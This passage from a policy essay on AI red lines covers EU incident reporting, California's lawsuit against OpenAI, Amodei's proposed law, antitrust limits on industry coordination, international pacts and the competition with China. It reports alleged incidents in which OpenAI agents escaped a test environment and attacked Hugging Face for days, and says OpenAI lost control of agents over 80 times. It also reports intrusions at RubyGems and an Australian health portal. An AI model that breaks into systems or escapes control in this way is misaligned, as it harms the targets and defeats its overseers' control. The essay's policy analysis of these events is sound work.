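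The Act's duty to report serious incidents has already proved weak. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two cases from 2026, one at RubyGems, a public repository of programmers' code, and one at a health portal run by Australia's government. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems case and has not disclosed whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. This may be partly because it is unclear what counts as a serious incident. The Act defines one by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a system but does little visible damage may fall outside that definition, even though red lines are meant to catch that behaviour. The Institute recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

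### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old, broad areas of law. One forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The other, public nuisance, covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, such as polluting a river. A court can order whoever causes a nuisance to end it.

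According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. The attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and then tested them in an environment they could escape. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

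The deception claim matters most for red lines. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control, and the complaint alleges that it broke its own internal policies. If the state wins on that point, prosecutors in California can enforce every published safety commitment, with or without SB 53. The nuisance claim could go further, since a judge might set a red line for OpenAI alone by forbidding it to test certain models without specified safeguards.

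Courts are poorly placed to draw such lines for the whole industry. They act after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the harm is an irreversible catastrophe. They also hear the facts of one dispute, and an appeal can take years. The suit may still bring out information that voluntary reporting has not, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over its records.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

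Amodei's November essay outlines a five-part law that would act earlier. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine each model for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators. The law would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by requiring a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Finally, it would moderate how fast capability advances across the industry.

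The testing requirement contains the strongest power in any of these instruments. The government could block a training run, a commercial release, or a company's purely internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Covering internal use is essential because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models.

But "unacceptable" is a standard, not a rule, so officials would have to judge each model case by case, with all the drawbacks of that approach. An administration could also use the power against a company it disliked, and Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Published limits would be a stronger protection, because a company below the limit could prove that officials had no grounds to stop it.

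Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that a federal law should override state laws, but only on the safety functions that the federal law itself covers, leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety. If Congress overrode the state laws in exchange for weak federal duties, the country would have fewer enforceable rules than it has now.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything the Democrats passed, and that they were unlikely to get enough Republican votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, thinking Republicans had "seen the consequences of their inaction". Either way, a law that lets the government block models is unlikely to take effect soon.

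### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

Without a law, the frontier companies could in theory sign a contract never to cross a given line. In the United States this might be illegal, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without asking why the companies made them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An agreement to withhold better models looks like a limit on output.

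Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and a trade association could not decide otherwise.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 tests whether AI companies can legally coordinate a slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay that proposed pacing the frontier, and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. On 18 September,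 four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, arguing that a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from such public statements.

Competitors can lawfully act alike if they haven't agreed to, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the statements amounted to an agreement. Companies that cannot negotiate in private can still converge on a focal point, in Schelling's sense, such as a conspicuous limit that one of them announces. But this is legally awkward, because the more clearly the others say they will stop there too, the more they seem to be accepting an offer.

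The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do. A company that adopts its own limit makes no agreement with its competitors. Sharing warnings about dangerous behaviour takes nothing away from customers, but a joint promise not to train below a given perplexity keeps a better product off the market. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the Accord gives them little protection because a president's signature does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

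Some senators tried to solve the problem by adding an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", a way of keeping smaller rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership.

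Most antitrust specialists also oppose an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel, and the most common answer was that companies need guidance instead. A company could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue. One contributor noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought an independent standards organisation could handle safety within existing law. A contributor who cited the engineers' case warned against letting antitrust officials trade competition for safety, because the officials have no safety expertise and other interest groups would soon want the same treatment. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing, but it would probably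 make companies less nervous about talking to each other.

A simpler solution is for companies to ask the government for a limit and then obey it, which they may lawfully do. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the September plaintiffs say they don't object to this. The antitrust obstacle is therefore more a reason for legislators to set the line than a reason to have none. Leaving the line to legislators would also reduce some of the suspicion that large companies want limits to keep out competitors, because a legislature can exempt small companies and hear from them first.

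### International efforts

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international agreement, with strong means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its more than 200 prominent supporters included Hinton, Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Less than a month before that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

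Its organisers left the specific lines for governments to negotiate, so someone still has to draft them. The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, which The Future Society convenes regularly, has taken on part of that job by working on measurable thresholds. Such groups have no authority over anyone, but their drafts could matter a lot if negotiations start, for the reason Schelling gave about mediators.

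On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In one respect the Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to stop if they could not keep severe risks below a threshold.

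Two weeks later Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If governments meet that timetable, they will finish about eleven months after the Global Call's deadline, and the framework could still omit red lines. The Secretary-General can convene governments but cannot bind them, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, which include the United States and China, can veto an attempt to enforce a limit there.

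### Would strict limits hand the lead to rivals?

The American government's main objection is that limits would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The objection is serious because if companies that obey a rule lose their lead to companies that ignore it, the most capable models will belong to the people least interested in making them safe.

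Amodei accepts much of it, and also opposes a full pause because authoritarian states must not "build AI first". The disagreement is about how much a country can safely slow down. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and slows to half its normal pace while its rival continues at full speed. The gap closes by half a month every month, so the rival draws level after 16 months. In that time the United States makes eight months of progress and gains eight extra months for safety work. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but the United States would still gain only eight months, the length of its lead, unless the rival also slowed down.

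In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two", which is more than an eight-month lead could provide. This is why the plan pairs limits at home with measures to slow China, including export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If those measures held the rival to three quarters of the American companies' normal pace, it would take 32 months to catch up, and the United States would gain 16 months. The numbers are invented and the real lead is uncertain, but in general the country in the lead can sustain a unilateral limit for a while, and how long depends on how well the other measures work.

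The rival might also slow down without being forced to, for two reasons, though neither is certain enough to rely on. Companies that learn by studying the leader's published methods and copying its outputs will have less to work with if the leader holds back. The danger of losing control of a model also falls first on whoever builds it, so China has its own reasons to want limits.

Some red lines, such as a ban on rewarding the chain of thought or a rule that frontier training must have no live internet access, would slow a company much less than a limit on general capability. A government worried about China could adopt those first. For stricter limits, an agreement with China would be worth far more than a head start, but American policy makes one harder to reach. Export controls gain time by holding back the country whose cooperation a lasting limit needs, and Chinese officials may reasonably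 suspect that a "safety" limit proposed by the leading country is meant to preserve its lead. The United States could respond by offering to relax some controls once inspectors can verify compliance, but it would then be giving up measures that let it slow down without falling behind.
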